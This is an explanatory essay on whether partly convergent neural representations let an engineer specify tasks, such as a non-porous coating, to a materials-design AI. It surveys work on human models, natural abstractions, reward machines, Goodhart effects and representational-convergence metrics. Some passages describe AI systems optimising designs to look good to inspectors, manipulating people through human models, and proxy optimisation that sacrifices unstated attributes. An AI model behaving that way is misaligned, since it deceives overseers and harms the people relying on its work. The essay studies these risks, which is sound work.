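# Whether Partly Convergent Representations Are Enough for a Shared Task Vocabulary

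## Giving a machine a task in shared terms

A task vocabulary is the set of terms someone uses to state a task, its goal and its constraints to a machine. It works when the machine and the person stating the task (the specifier) apply each term to the same things. Two people can usually do this without effort because they share a language and much of their experience. A neural network shares much less with its user, but it learns from data about the same world. Networks trained separately by different groups tend to encode the same inputs in partly similar ways, which researchers call representational convergence. Some of these encodings also resemble human concepts. AI safety researchers have not settled how much resemblance a task vocabulary needs. The question is most pressing for machines that model one narrow domain very well but do not model people at all.

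Suppose an engineer has a system for designing materials that was trained on atomic structures and their simulated energies, with no text and no record of what anyone wanted. She asks it for the hardest non-porous coating it can find, and it searches a very large number of candidate structures and returns one. By "non-porous" she means that liquid will not get through to the metal underneath, but the system's nearest equivalent may be a quantity that tracks how much empty space a structure contains. The two criteria agree on most familiar solids but not on a dense film with a few very fine channels running from top to bottom, which leaks even though it contains hardly any empty space.

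A term's extension for a person or machine is the set of cases to which they apply it. The système's extension of "non-porous" includes the leaking film, but the engineer's does not. If the system returns that film, she has a specification error, which is an outcome that satisfies the task as the machine applies its terms but not as the specifier meant them. A specification error differs from a wrong prediction of hardness because it can occur even when every calculation is correct.

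The components of such a system already exist. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Many of them predict energies and forces from the positions of atoms, and their training data contain nothing about engineers. A few of the 59 are general language models, which do learn from human text. A model that predicts energies and forces doesn't design anything by itself, so a design system would combine it with a search procedure.

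### The case for leaving people out

Much research on directing advanced AI instead has the system learn what people want from what they say, do and approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant, writing as researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), call what the system learns a human model and give several reasons to look for an alternative. They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures they use to judge whether they have got it, such as approving a design after looking at it for a limited time. A human model captures the procedures, so a system that optimises hard for approval can drift away from what people wanted.

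Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of an AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. The developers run it in a sandbox on invented city data, then on more outlandish data, and each time the designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. In Kumar and Garrabrant's view, whether the developers should trust the system depends on what information it has. If it has information about transit but none about people, a good-looking design is fair evidence of a good design, because the system could not have optimized for how the design looks to people. If it models people, part of its search may have gone into pleasing them.

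This is a point about conditional probability. Let G stand for a design's being good and L for its looking good to the inspectors. Then

P(G | L) = P(L | G) P(G) / [P(L | G) P(G) + P(L | not G) P(not G)]

and a model of the inspectors tends to raise P(L | not G), the chance that a bad design passes. To take invented numbers, let half of all designs be good and let every good one pass. If one bad design in twenty also passes, a design that passes is good about 95% of the time. If half of the bad ones pass, the figure drops to 67%. Kumar and Garrabrant call what the developers lose here an independent audit, and they compare the system to a student who prepares from past exam papers instead of the subject. They concede that leaving out human models does not cure the problem entirely. Developers who reject a flawed design, debug the system and try again are themselves selecting for designs that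 get past them, though this pressure is weaker because it acts less often.

Bugs are also more dangerous in a system that has detailed knowledge of human preferences. If a sign error makes the system pursue the reverse of its objective, the result is worse when the objective concerns people than when it concerns puzzles. Knowledge of human psychology makes manipulation easier, and if a system accurately encodes its owners' values, hostile parties can try to influence it by threatening what the owners value. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer, and that a system which predicts agents is slightly more likely to contain agent-like parts with their own aims.

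Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a design built around this restriction. A genie, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's terminology, is an advanced AI that pursues a series of limited goals for its user. The designers of a behaviorist genie stop it from modelling minds in more detail than a list of approved models allows, though it could still be extremely good with material objects and technology. Arbital sketches two ways to build one. The first is an AI that detects when a problem is turning into a problem about minds and routes it to the approved models. The second is an AI that runs on known algorithms, does not improve itself, and has been shaped by its builders to have little ability to model humans. The first approach needs a reliable test for when the AI is modelling a person. This test is demanding because it must also cover the modelling of anything people have affected, including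 a coated pump.

In a comment below the Arbital article, a reader doubts that people would give up so much usefulness for safety, and adds that if a system is under control only until it starts modeling people, something is deeply wrong with it anyway. The objection about usefulness applies less to the coating designer than to a general assistant, because a network that predicts forces between atoms has no model of people to remove.

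### How ordinary words bring people back

Arbital acknowledges that the restriction blocks obvious ways of identifying what the user values, even for limited commands. The engineer's request shows why this is a problem. A layer counts as a "coating" when somebody puts it on an object to protect or improve it, which can't be determined from the positions of the atoms. "Non-porous" doesn't specify what must not get through, or for how long. A colleague would settle this by thinking about what the part is for. The engineer also hasn't mentioned that the film must stick to steel and must not poison whoever handles it.

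Kumar and Garrabrant recognise that explicit specifications usually omit things people care about, which is one reason researchers want machines to work out more for themselves. But they find it hard to see how a machine could turn a vague task into a correct specification without modelling humans. Even tasks that seem independent of people may still involve them. A transit network is for passengers, and a puzzle contains information about whoever set it. Their position therefore requires humans, or systems that do not model humans, to first translate useful tasks into well-specified ones that do not refer to people. They do not present their arguments as decisive. They conclude that designers who use human models should do so very well, and should decide whether to use them at the start of a design.

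The engineer could try the translation herself, for example by replacing "coating" with "a layer of this thickness bonded to this alloy", and "non-porous" with "containing no continuous path wide enough for a water molecule". Her new wording depends less on a human point of view, but it introduces new terms, such as "bonded" and "path", which the machine has to apply as she does. She can define those too, but at some point the definitions have to stop at terms that she and the machine already apply in the same way.

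### Concepts that any good learner would form

One proposal is that such terms could come from the domain itself. If matter is organised so that anyone who learns to predict it well ends up with roughly the same concepts, then the engineer and the machine each have those concepts before they communicate. She would need to indicate which concept she means, but the machine would not need any information about her.

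The natural abstraction hypothesis is the best-known claim of this kind. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) divides it into three parts. For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information that matters far away from it (abstractability). These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language (human-compatibility). A wide variety of minds and machines learn approximately the same summaries (convergence). A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is all anyone needs to predict the rest of the gearbox. In a box of perfectly elastic bouncing balls, collisions wipe out every detail except the total energy, the number of balls and the volume, which are the quantities in the ideal gas law.

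Later work defines this kind of summary more exactly as a natural latent, a variable that explains all the dependence between parts of a system and can be determined from any single part. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. An observer can measure it in either half of the container and, once they know it, can learn nothing more about one half by examining the other. Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, disagree about how far such results would make it possible to translate a machine's concepts into human ones.

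In AXRP's 2022 interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth supports the hypothesis with an argument about how children learn words. There are 2^n possible n-bit images and 2^(2^n) ways to sort them into apples and non-apples. A learner that treated all of these ways as equally likely would need about 2^n labelled examples to find the right one, with n around a million. A baby needs one or two, so it must already have a short list of categories that a word might name, and the speaker must have nearly the same list. The counting is sound, but babies and their parents have the same kind of brain, so the argument alone cannot establish whether the list comes from the world or from the brain. This matters for a materials model, which shares the engineer's world but not the engineer's kind of brain.

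The hypothesis has stronger and weaker forms. On the strong form, the structure of the world fixes the summaries, and any learner that must predict well with limited resources will find them. Human concepts are then mostly these summaries, and we can specify them precisely. On the weak form, learners converge when their data, aims and constraints are similar enough, and the results will often include human concepts. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay of May 2026, defends a weak form by analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both needed to move fast through water, but the shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid look quite different despite living in the same water. The essay proposes that shared concepts may likewise depend on shared physics, on living at a similar scale, on similar senses, or on learning from human data. A reply below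 the essay objects that the pressures that matter, to predict accurately and to save time and space, are nearly universal, and that convergence which requires anything more is too weak to be interesting.

The coating designer meets only some of the essay's conditions. It shares physics with the engineer but not scale, since it works with atoms and she works with pumps, and it has nothing like her senses. The weak form therefore gives more reason to expect agreement on "crystal" than on "leak". Evidence that similar models converge does little to establish the strong form, as the essay points out, because similarly trained learners would converge under the weak form too.

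Neither form guarantees sharp boundaries. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth treats words as names for clusters of similar things, so "fish" can have a well-defined centre and typical ways of varying while whales sit at its edge. He also allows that some human concepts may not match the natural divisions at all. This does little harm in conversation, but an instruction to a machine must either apply or not apply to each candidate. "Solid film" is a coarse concept, and the difference between a film with closed bubbles and one with connected channels is a fine distinction within it. Two parties can agree on which things are films and still disagree about which of them leak.

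### Which features the two sides share

Testing any of this requires looking inside the machine. A network turns each input into an internal numerical state, called its representation of that input. A feature is a property of inputs that the network encodes and can use, whether or not people have a word for it.

People and machines share some features. Which elements a solid contains is probably one, and these features are the natural material for a task vocabulary. Anything else that the machine encodes is, from the specifier's side, a residual feature, and it makes a practical difference how many machines have it. Some residual features are common to most models. Others are peculiar to one model or to one family, where "family" may mean models that descend from a single base model, or models that share a developer's architecture, data and training recipe. (There are gaps in the opposite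 direction as well: the engineer can tell a pleasant finish from an ugly one, and the coating designer has no feature for that at all.)

Edamadaka and colleagues found both patterns among models of matter. On materials like those in the training data, the strong models represented structures in similar ways, while the weaker ones each represented them differently. MACE-OFF was an exception, since it predicted the energies of small molecules well but only weakly resembled the other strong models. On large molecules very unlike the materials that most of the models had trained on, nearly all the models performed poorly, yet they encoded almost the same information, which left out key chemical features.

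An engineer could thus expose a quirk of one model by comparing its output with that of a second, independently built model. She would learn little where both lack the same information. Edamadaka and colleagues compared models with other models, so their results cannot show which of the common features a chemist would recognise.

### Three answers

On an optimistic view, the engineer and the machine need to agree only on coarse concepts. Wentworth told AXRP that people care about abstractions such as trees and windows, and hardly at all about fluctuations in quantum fields. Once a machine has the right broad categories, a request could mean far fewer things, and a few examples may settle which one is meant. Most solids either obviously leak or obviously do not, so the engineer and the machine would rarely disagree.

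The opposing view is that this kind of agreement fails as soon as a strong optimizer relies on it. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes its main illustration from image classifiers, which correctly label apples in ordinary photographs. A small amount of deliberate optimization produces a picture that people still see as an apple but the network classifies with high confidence as a toaster. Even without an attacker, a search for the most apple-like image possible ends in something that people would not accept as an apple. Asking for the "hardest" material similarly sends the search towards extreme structures. The models of matter lost information on materials unlike their training data, and a new material is likely to be one of these. The essay also describes a partial remedy, at least in vision. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give consistent answers across several resolutions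 of the same image, and the alterations that still fooled these networks made sense to people. To turn a cloud into a mountain, for example, the attack added a dark outline and reused the white as snow.

There may also be no general answer, as the overlap needed may depend on the task and on whether anyone can notice the errors. A request for any non-porous film harder than the present one needs less overlap than a request for the hardest film possible. The audit argument helps here too, because a machine that knows nothing of the engineer has not picked a film for its ability to get past her. But her test must measure what she means by "non-porous". If she checks for pores by calculating the film's density, she measures empty space instead of leakage, as the machine did, and the film with the fine channels passes. If she runs water over it for a month, she will catch the fast leaks but may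 miss one that takes eight years to reach the steel.

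## How fine a task's terms must be

How fine a task's terms must be depends on how much the things that fit the same description differ in value to the person specifying the task. Suppose an engineer asks a machine for a "non-porous" film to protect a steel pump. Many different films fit that word, and the machine could return any of them. She needs a finer word only if some of those films would serve her pump worse than others, for example by letting water reach the steel after eight years.

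### Terms as a partition of outcomes

Let V(o) be the value of an outcome o to the specifier. A vocabulary sorts outcomes into cells, and two outcomes share a cell when no statement in the vocabulary distinguishes them. For example, the terms "hard" and "non-porous" make four cells, one for each combination of yes and no. Each outcome belongs to exactly one cell, so the cells form a partition.

Suppose the specifier knows which cell C contains the best outcome, o*, and asks for that cell. The machine returns some outcome o from C, and her words do nothing to determine which one. Then

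V(o*) − V(o) ≤ (highest V in C) − (lowest V in C)

and she loses at most the spread in value within the cell she named. If she suspects that C has some terrible members, she can ask for a different cell whose worst member is better. But if the machine might return the worst member of any cell, no request can guarantee her more than the best of these worst cases. To do better she needs a new term that splits a cell.

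For example, suppose a film that never leaks is worth 100 to her, one that leaks after eight years is worth 60, and one that leaks within a week is worth nothing. A term that excludes only films that leak within a week leaves a spread of 40 in value, and a term that excludes neither kind of leaky film leaves a spread of 100. Adding words for colour would multiply the number of cells without reducing the spread.

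A similar bound holds when she gives the machine a score S to maximise. Let S differ from V by at most ε for every outcome, and let ô be the outcome with the highest score. Then

V(o*) ≤ S(o*) + ε ≤ S(ô) + ε ≤ V(ô) + 2ε

so she loses at most 2ε. If S gives every outcome in a cell the midpoint of that cell's values, ε is half the largest spread, and the bound comes to that spread again.

Both bounds depend on the worst case, so they can be large even when a vocabulary is nearly always right. If 98% of the films a machine accepts as non-porous are sound, the other 2% still leave a spread of 100. The bounds also apply to the cells the machine actually uses. V may hardly vary within the class of films the engineer has in mind but vary a great deal within the slightly different class the machine searches.

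### When one decision leads to another

A machine that acts many times can make many small mistakes of this kind. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) works out how they add up in a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice. The process has states, actions, a probability for each possible next state, a reward between 0 and 1 for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Q*(s, a) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards.

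Abel and colleagues merge states into cells. They allow two states s₁ and s₂ to share a cell only if

|Q*(s₁, a) − Q*(s₂, a)| ≤ ε for every action a

and they give each cell the weighted average of its members' rewards and transitions. An agent solves this smaller problem and then, in the original one, takes whatever action is best for the cell it is in. From any starting state s, its expected total reward V_cell(s) satisfies

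V*(s) − V_cell(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

where V*(s) is the reward from acting optimally. The proof has three steps. Averaging over a cell distorts the value of an action by at most ε at each step, and the discounted sum of these distortions is at most ε/(1 − γ). Choosing the best action on distorted values costs at most twice that, for the same reason as in the argument about scores. The agent then makes such a choice at every step, and summing these costs introduces the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

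Long tasks therefore need much finer terms than single choices do. Abel and colleagues set γ to 0.95 in all their experiments, which makes the bound 800ε. The total reward cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), or 20, so the bound guarantees nothing once ε reaches 0.025.

In the experiments, some tasks tolerated coarse terms better than others. In a grid called Upworld, the agent earns reward only at the top, and moving sideways makes no difference. All states in a row can therefore share a cell without loss, so a grid of ten rows needs only ten cells, however wide it is. In Taxi, where an agent must pick up passengers and deliver them, merging states didn't reduce performance until ε reached a value somewhere between 0.02 and 0.025, and then performance dropped sharply. Abel and colleagues attribute the drop to the fact that the task has a goal: once the cells lose information the agent needs to reach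 it, the agent earns nothing. In a randomly generated problem with 100 states, where many policies are nearly optimal, performance declined gradually. A coating that must keep steel dry is more like Taxi, since a film that lets in even a little water may be useless.

This way of merging states relies on Q*, which already contains the specifier's values. A machine that has no model of her can only group states by what happens in them. Abel and colleagues also bound the loss when states share a cell because their rewards, and their chances of moving into each other cell, agree to within ε. With n states it is

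2ε (1 + γ(n − 1)) / (1 − γ)³

which for 100 states and γ = 0.95 is about 1.5 million times ε. The guarantee disappears unless ε is below roughly 0.000013. Actual losses may be far smaller, because these are worst-case bounds, and even this version assumes that the rewards are known. Still, agreement about how the world behaves gives a much weaker guarantee than agreement about what matters in it, and comparisons between models of matter mostly concern the former.

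### Terms that the machine detects unreliably

The agent in these proofs always knows which cell it is in, but a machine that relies on sensors or learned classifiers will sometimes apply a term to the wrong case. Researchers have studied this problem with reward machines, a formal language for stating tasks. A reward machine lists the stages of a task, the propositions that move the agent from one stage to another, and the reward for each move. Programmers can write one directly or translate it from other formal languages, including versions of temporal logic.

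In a common test, a simulated robot on a 12-by-9 grid must collect coffee and then take it to an office. A labelling function determines at each step whether the propositions "coffee" and "office" are true, so it fixes the extension of each term. Most methods for learning reward machines assume that it never makes a mistake. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, drop this assumption. They show first how little a detection may mean when the event is rare. Coffee is available in 2 of the 108 squares. If a sensor gives the right answer 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee, the probability of coffee when the sensor fires is

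(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

The engineer would face the same problem with a machine that judged porosity correctly 99% of the time if only about one candidate in fifty were sound.

Parac and colleagues' method, Prob-IRM, learns the reward machine from the agent's noisy record of events and keeps a probability for each stage of the task. They compared it with ISA, an earlier method that takes every label as correct, and with an agent that had a correct, hand-written reward machine. When a sensor reported an event, the report was right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, depending on the run. In the main experiments only the sensor for the first event that the task required was noisy. (For a task that began with either coffee or mail, both of those sensors were.)

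On the coffee task, Prob-IRM did as well as the hand-written reward machine at every noise level, though it took longer to learn. ISA performed well with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones. When the robot had to visit four locations in order, ISA never converged with noisy sensors. Prob-IRM still succeeded at the 90% setting but did worse at the 80% setting because of one difficult random seed. Prob-IRM also solved all three tasks in a second environment, where a ball moves continuously among coloured balls and must touch certain colours in a fully or partly fixed order.

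Longer instructions were more vulnerable to sensor errors. With sensors that were 80% accurate, agents learned to visit up to three locations in sequence, did worse with four, and mostly failed with five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of recording a success without errors falls exponentially with task length. As a rough guide, if each event has a 0.8 probability of being recorded correctly, all three events in a sequence will be correct 51% of the time, and all five in a longer one only 33%. So even if each term in a task vocabulary is fairly reliable, an instruction that combines many of them may be too unreliable to use.

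Noise can even make an exact statement of the task work less well than a learned one. When Parac and colleagues made all the relevant sensors noisy in the coffee task, Prob-IRM did better than the hand-written reward machine. False detections raised the estimate, by the agent with the hand-written machine, that it had already finished, which could end its attempt too early. This estimate rose more slowly with the machine that Prob-IRM had learned. When the sensors were trained classifiers, neither agent performed optimally. In all the tests, the researchers assumed that the agent could tell with certainty when an attempt had ended and whether it had succeeded. The agent therefore had, in effect, feedback in the specifier's own terms, which the engineer lacks when a leak takes years to appear.

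Repeated observations reduce random errors but not disagreements about meaning. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) describes a mining robot that must dig up gold and deliver it to a depot but cannot reliably distinguish gold from iron pyrite. The robot gives one pyrite square a 0.6 probability of containing gold. If it treats each dig there as independent evidence, its estimated probability of having found gold after n digs is 1 − 0.4ⁿ, which is 84% after two digs and 99% after five, although it has collected only pyrite. Li and colleagues point out that a model's errors on repeated queries are correlated, and that ignoring this can be dangerous. One of their alternatives is a model that estimates the current stage of the task directly from the whole history.

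They also prove that the choice of detector does not change which behaviour is optimal, although a good detector can make that behaviour easier to learn. This holds only if the agent receives the true rewards during training. A faulty term does lasting harm when it defines the goal and nothing else corrects it. The coating designer is in this position, and it will accept the film with fine channels no matter how many times it checks.

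### What search does to a small disagreement

Suppose the machine accepts 1,000 coatings as non-porous, and people would reject 20 of them. If it picks one at random, it has a 2% chance of picking a reject. If it picks the hardest, that chance depends on whether the rejects tend to be harder than the rest.

To calculate this, let the hardness of the 980 sound coatings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the 20 rejects follow the same distribution shifted up by d. The hardest coating is then a reject with probability

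∫ 20 φ(x − d) Φ(x − d)¹⁹ Φ(x)⁹⁸⁰ dx

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal score is below x. The table compares this with two gentler ways of choosing.

| Average extra hardness of the 20 rejects | Any coating at random | One at random from the hardest tenth | The hardest coating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 standard deviation | 2% | 8% | 27% |
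| 2 standard deviations | 2% | 15% | 85% |

The error rate rises because rejects are overrepresented among extreme scores. If a coating's hardness is x standard deviations above the mean of the sound ones, the odds that it is a reject are e^(dx − d²/2) times the odds in the whole set. When x is 3, this factor is about 12 if d is 1 and about 55 if d is 2.

A wider search can increase the risk of picking a reject even if the vocabulary stays the same. If 2% of the accepted coatings are rejects and they are one standard deviation harder on average, the hardest coating is a reject about 15% of the time among 100 candidates, 27% among 1,000 and 67% among a million. If the rejects are instead one standard deviation softer, the hardest of 1,000 is a reject less than 0.1% of the time. The share of cases on which two parties disagree is therefore a poor guide to the risk without knowing how those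 cases score on whatever the machine maximises.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways this happens. In the coating example, selection alone is enough to cause it, since the machine is not trying to deceive anyone and does not change how hardness relates to leaking.

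The middle column of the table shows what the engineer gains by asking for a coating that is hard enough instead of the hardest possible. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) builds a similar idea into training by replacing a single objective with many requirements, each with its own measure, set of test cases and threshold for acceptable loss. Once a system meets a requirement, it gains nothing by exceeding it, so extra hardness cannot make up for a leak. This method does not correct a requirement that uses the wrong term, and the paper leaves open how to choose requirements that capture people's intentions.

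In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also propose limiting the search as the remedy. Their agent knows its environment well and maximises a fixed proxy for what its designer wants. They argue that, under certain conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe while highly competent pursuit of the proxy is catastrophic. In one of their examples, a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software would struggle to get a single change accepted if it acted at random, let alone cause a disaster. They also report that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results.

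Marklund and colleagues measure in bits how fine a specification is. A proxy built from a designer's k-bit message can carry at most k bits of information about what she wants, and they argue that a safe proxy would need an impractically large number of bits. Their conclusion concerns very capable agents with a vast range of possible outcomes. A system that can only return the description of a film has fewer ways to do harm, so a much shorter message may be enough. But the same system becomes riskier if its makers enlarge the search or let it run the factory.

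### Attributes that the task leaves out

In the examples so far, the engineer's request at least mentioned porosity, but it left out adhesion and toxicity. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens to things a task leaves out.

In this model, the world has L attributes, and the human's utility U rises with each of them. For the coating, the attributes might be hardness, sealing, adhesion and safety to touch, so L = 4. A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which combinations s are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so reducing one frees resources for others. Each attribute has a lower limit. The human gives a robot a proxy objective that depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase the proxy as far as it can.

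If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lower limit. Otherwise, the robot could still improve the proxy by slightly reducing an omitted attribute and using the freed resources to raise a named one. So if adhesion competes with hardness or sealing for the same resources, an engineer who asks only for hardness and sealing gets a film with the least adhesion possible.

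That result does not show that the human ends up worse off, since the gains in hardness might outweigh the losses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition under which they cannot. For every level of utility u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact, meaning here closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. When this holds, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push the human's utility below any given level, however low, as long as some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, without compactness, there is some proxy and some path for which this guarantee fails.

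Diminishing returns are one way to satisfy the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility U gained per unit of resources C spent on it, (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ). The condition holds if this sensitivity never increases and tends to zero as the attribute grows, U and C are each sums of separate terms for the attributes, and the resources needed for each additional unit of an attribute never approach zero. Further improvements to the named attributes then add less and less utility, while each still requires a sacrifice in other attributes.

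Their worked example is a system that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. If the designers name only two attributes, total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, whichever two they choose. The best possible state has 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. A robot that weights two named attributes equally ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a total of about 14.1. The loss is limited here because the constraint uses squares, so reducing an attribute below zero uses up resources instead of freeing them. Loss can be unlimited only if an omitted attribute can keep getting worse while still freeing resources. Adhesion cannot do this, since the worst a film can do is fall off, but harm to the people who handle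 it might come closer.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two remedies can work. In the first, the robot leaves every omitted attribute at its starting value. If the proxy measures the human's utility with those attributes held fixed, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. They acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot preserve a large and unknown set of attributes. With this remedy, the task vocabulary doesn't need a term for adhesion, but the machine must still represent adhesion in some form to keep it constant.

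The second remedy lets the human replace the proxy at regular intervals, but this is not enough by itself. A robot could accept an enormous loss in an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a named one, and the human's safest choice against such a robot is to turn it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only when this helps a named one. If the human names the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, small improvements in the proxy then also improve her utility. She can repeat this as conditions change, as long as the robot moves slowly enough for her to react and the J + 1 highest sensitivities are not all equal.

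Each remedy guarantees some improvement, and the two together lead to the best possible state. In each round, the human names only the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the robot holds the others fixed. The result also assumes that utility is concave and the constraint convex, so any local optimum is the best overall. A specifier therefore needs very few terms at a time, but over the whole process she needs a term for every attribute that matters and a way to tell how much each one currently matters.

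### Whether a wrong edge acts like an omission

The engineer and the machine both have a term for non-porosity, and their terms differ on only 20 films in 1,000. One can always describe such a difference as an omitted attribute. The machine's term is the engineer's plus an extra group of films, and whether a film belongs to that group affects her utility but not the machine's objective.

The comparison is inexact in two ways. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an omitted attribute always competes for resources, so optimisation pushes it down. But the 20 films may be no harder than the rest, in which case search leaves the error rate at 2%. The possible loss is also limited, because a film either belongs to the group or does not, and at worst the engineer gets the worst film in the group.

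If a machine draws a term's boundary in the wrong place, the harm this can do depends on why the boundary is wrong. Let q(o) measure how well a film seals, and suppose the engineer accepts films for which q(o) ≥ θ. The machine applies the same cut-off to its own measure, m(o). If m and q differ by at most e on every film the machine might consider, then every film it accepts has q(o) ≥ θ − e, however long it searches. A small shortfall can still do serious harm if films fail abruptly just below θ. The engineer can prevent this by raising the machine's cut-off to θ + e, but that rules out some good films.

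If m measures something else that only correlates with sealing on familiar films, there may be no such e. The machine can then find films for which m stays high while q falls, and the quality the engineer cares about behaves like an attribute she never mentioned. Suppose hardness and sealing share a budget of 10 units, and she asks for the hardest film with sealing of at least 6, which would have hardness 4 and sealing 6. A machine that overestimates sealing by 0.1 returns a film with hardness 4.1 and sealing 5.9. A machine whose "non-porous" tracks only the amount of empty space, which a dense film keeps low without losing hardness, returns one with hardness 10 and sealing 0.

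Both machines could agree with her about every film she has handled. To tell the machines apart, she would have to compare their judgements with hers on the unusual films that a search for hardness is likely to reach.

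## What measurements of convergence show to be shared

Studies of convergence mostly compare the internal states of two networks, and only indirectly their judgements about particular cases. Researchers give both networks the same inputs, or matched inputs such as a photograph and its caption, and record how each network represents every input. A representation is a list of numbers, so it marks a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers then compare how the points lie relative to one another, for example by checking whether two films that are close together in one network are also close together in the other. They don't compare the lists entry by entry because the lists may differ in length, and the tenth number in one network need not correspond to the tenth in the other.

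### Two scores for similarity

The simpler score counts shared neighbours. With m inputs, let N_A(i) be the k inputs closest to input i in network A, and N_B(i) the k closest in network B. The mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is

(1/m) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

which is 1 if every input has the same k neighbours in both networks. Unrelated representations score k/(m − 1) on average.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also takes account of how far apart the points are. Let aᵢ be network A's representation of input i, minus the average over all inputs, and let K_A(i, j) be the inner product aᵢ · aⱼ. With K_B defined in the same way for network B,

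CKA = Σᵢⱼ K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / √(Σᵢⱼ K_A(i, j)² × Σᵢⱼ K_B(i, j)²)

CKA is 1 only if rotating, reflecting and rescaling one network's points would turn them into the other's.

The two scores can differ widely. In this invented example, each network represents a film by a single number.

| Film | Position in network A | Position in network B | Nearest neighbour in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | Q |
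| Q | 20 | 2 | R |
| R | 21 | 3 | Q |
| S | 23 | 5 | R |
| T | 26 | 30 | S |

Every film has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap for k = 1 is 1. But the distances disagree, because network A sets film P apart from the rest and network B sets film T apart. When each representation is a single number, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two columns. The columns average 18 and 8, and the deviations from those averages give

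278² / (426 × 618) ≈ 0.29

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In the hypothesis, pictures and text correspond to the shadows, since both are produced by the same world.

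Their best-known evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They ran vision models on the pictures and language models on the captions, and measured neighbour overlap with k = 10. A network processes its input in successive layers, each with its own representation, so they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models.

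*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that it is unclear what representations are converging to. Huh and colleagues describe reality as a probability distribution over events, but a distribution is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. Knowledge of the distribution would presumably be a representation, but the hypothesis does not mention it. Most of the later dispute has been about the measurements.

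### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons why larger models can score higher on similarity even if they have nothing in common. First, wider models have more dimensions, and CKA between unrelated representations grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs. In the original test, some models had eight times as many dimensions as inputs. Second, deeper models have more pairs of layers to choose from, so the highest score is more likely to be high by luck.

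To remove both effects, they shuffle the captions so that the pairing with the pictures is random, then repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers. After many shuffles they take as a threshold τ the score that only about 5% of shuffled runs exceed. A real score s becomes

max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

so anything that chance could easily produce counts as zero, and a perfect score stays at 1.

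They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the original 1,024 items. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another score that depends on the overall geometry, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. However, a version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the models did not agree on how far away the shared neighbours were.

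Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which says that networks converge only on which inputs are near each other. They call this a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because networks that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours. They report little evidence of global convergence, but they don't claim to have shown that there is none, and the correlation of 0.45 is above zero.

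### Larger test sets

An item's ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1%, and some of them may not be very similar to it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested what happens when closer neighbours are available. They kept the 1,024 original items as queries but used each model's representations to find neighbours among as many as 15 million others.

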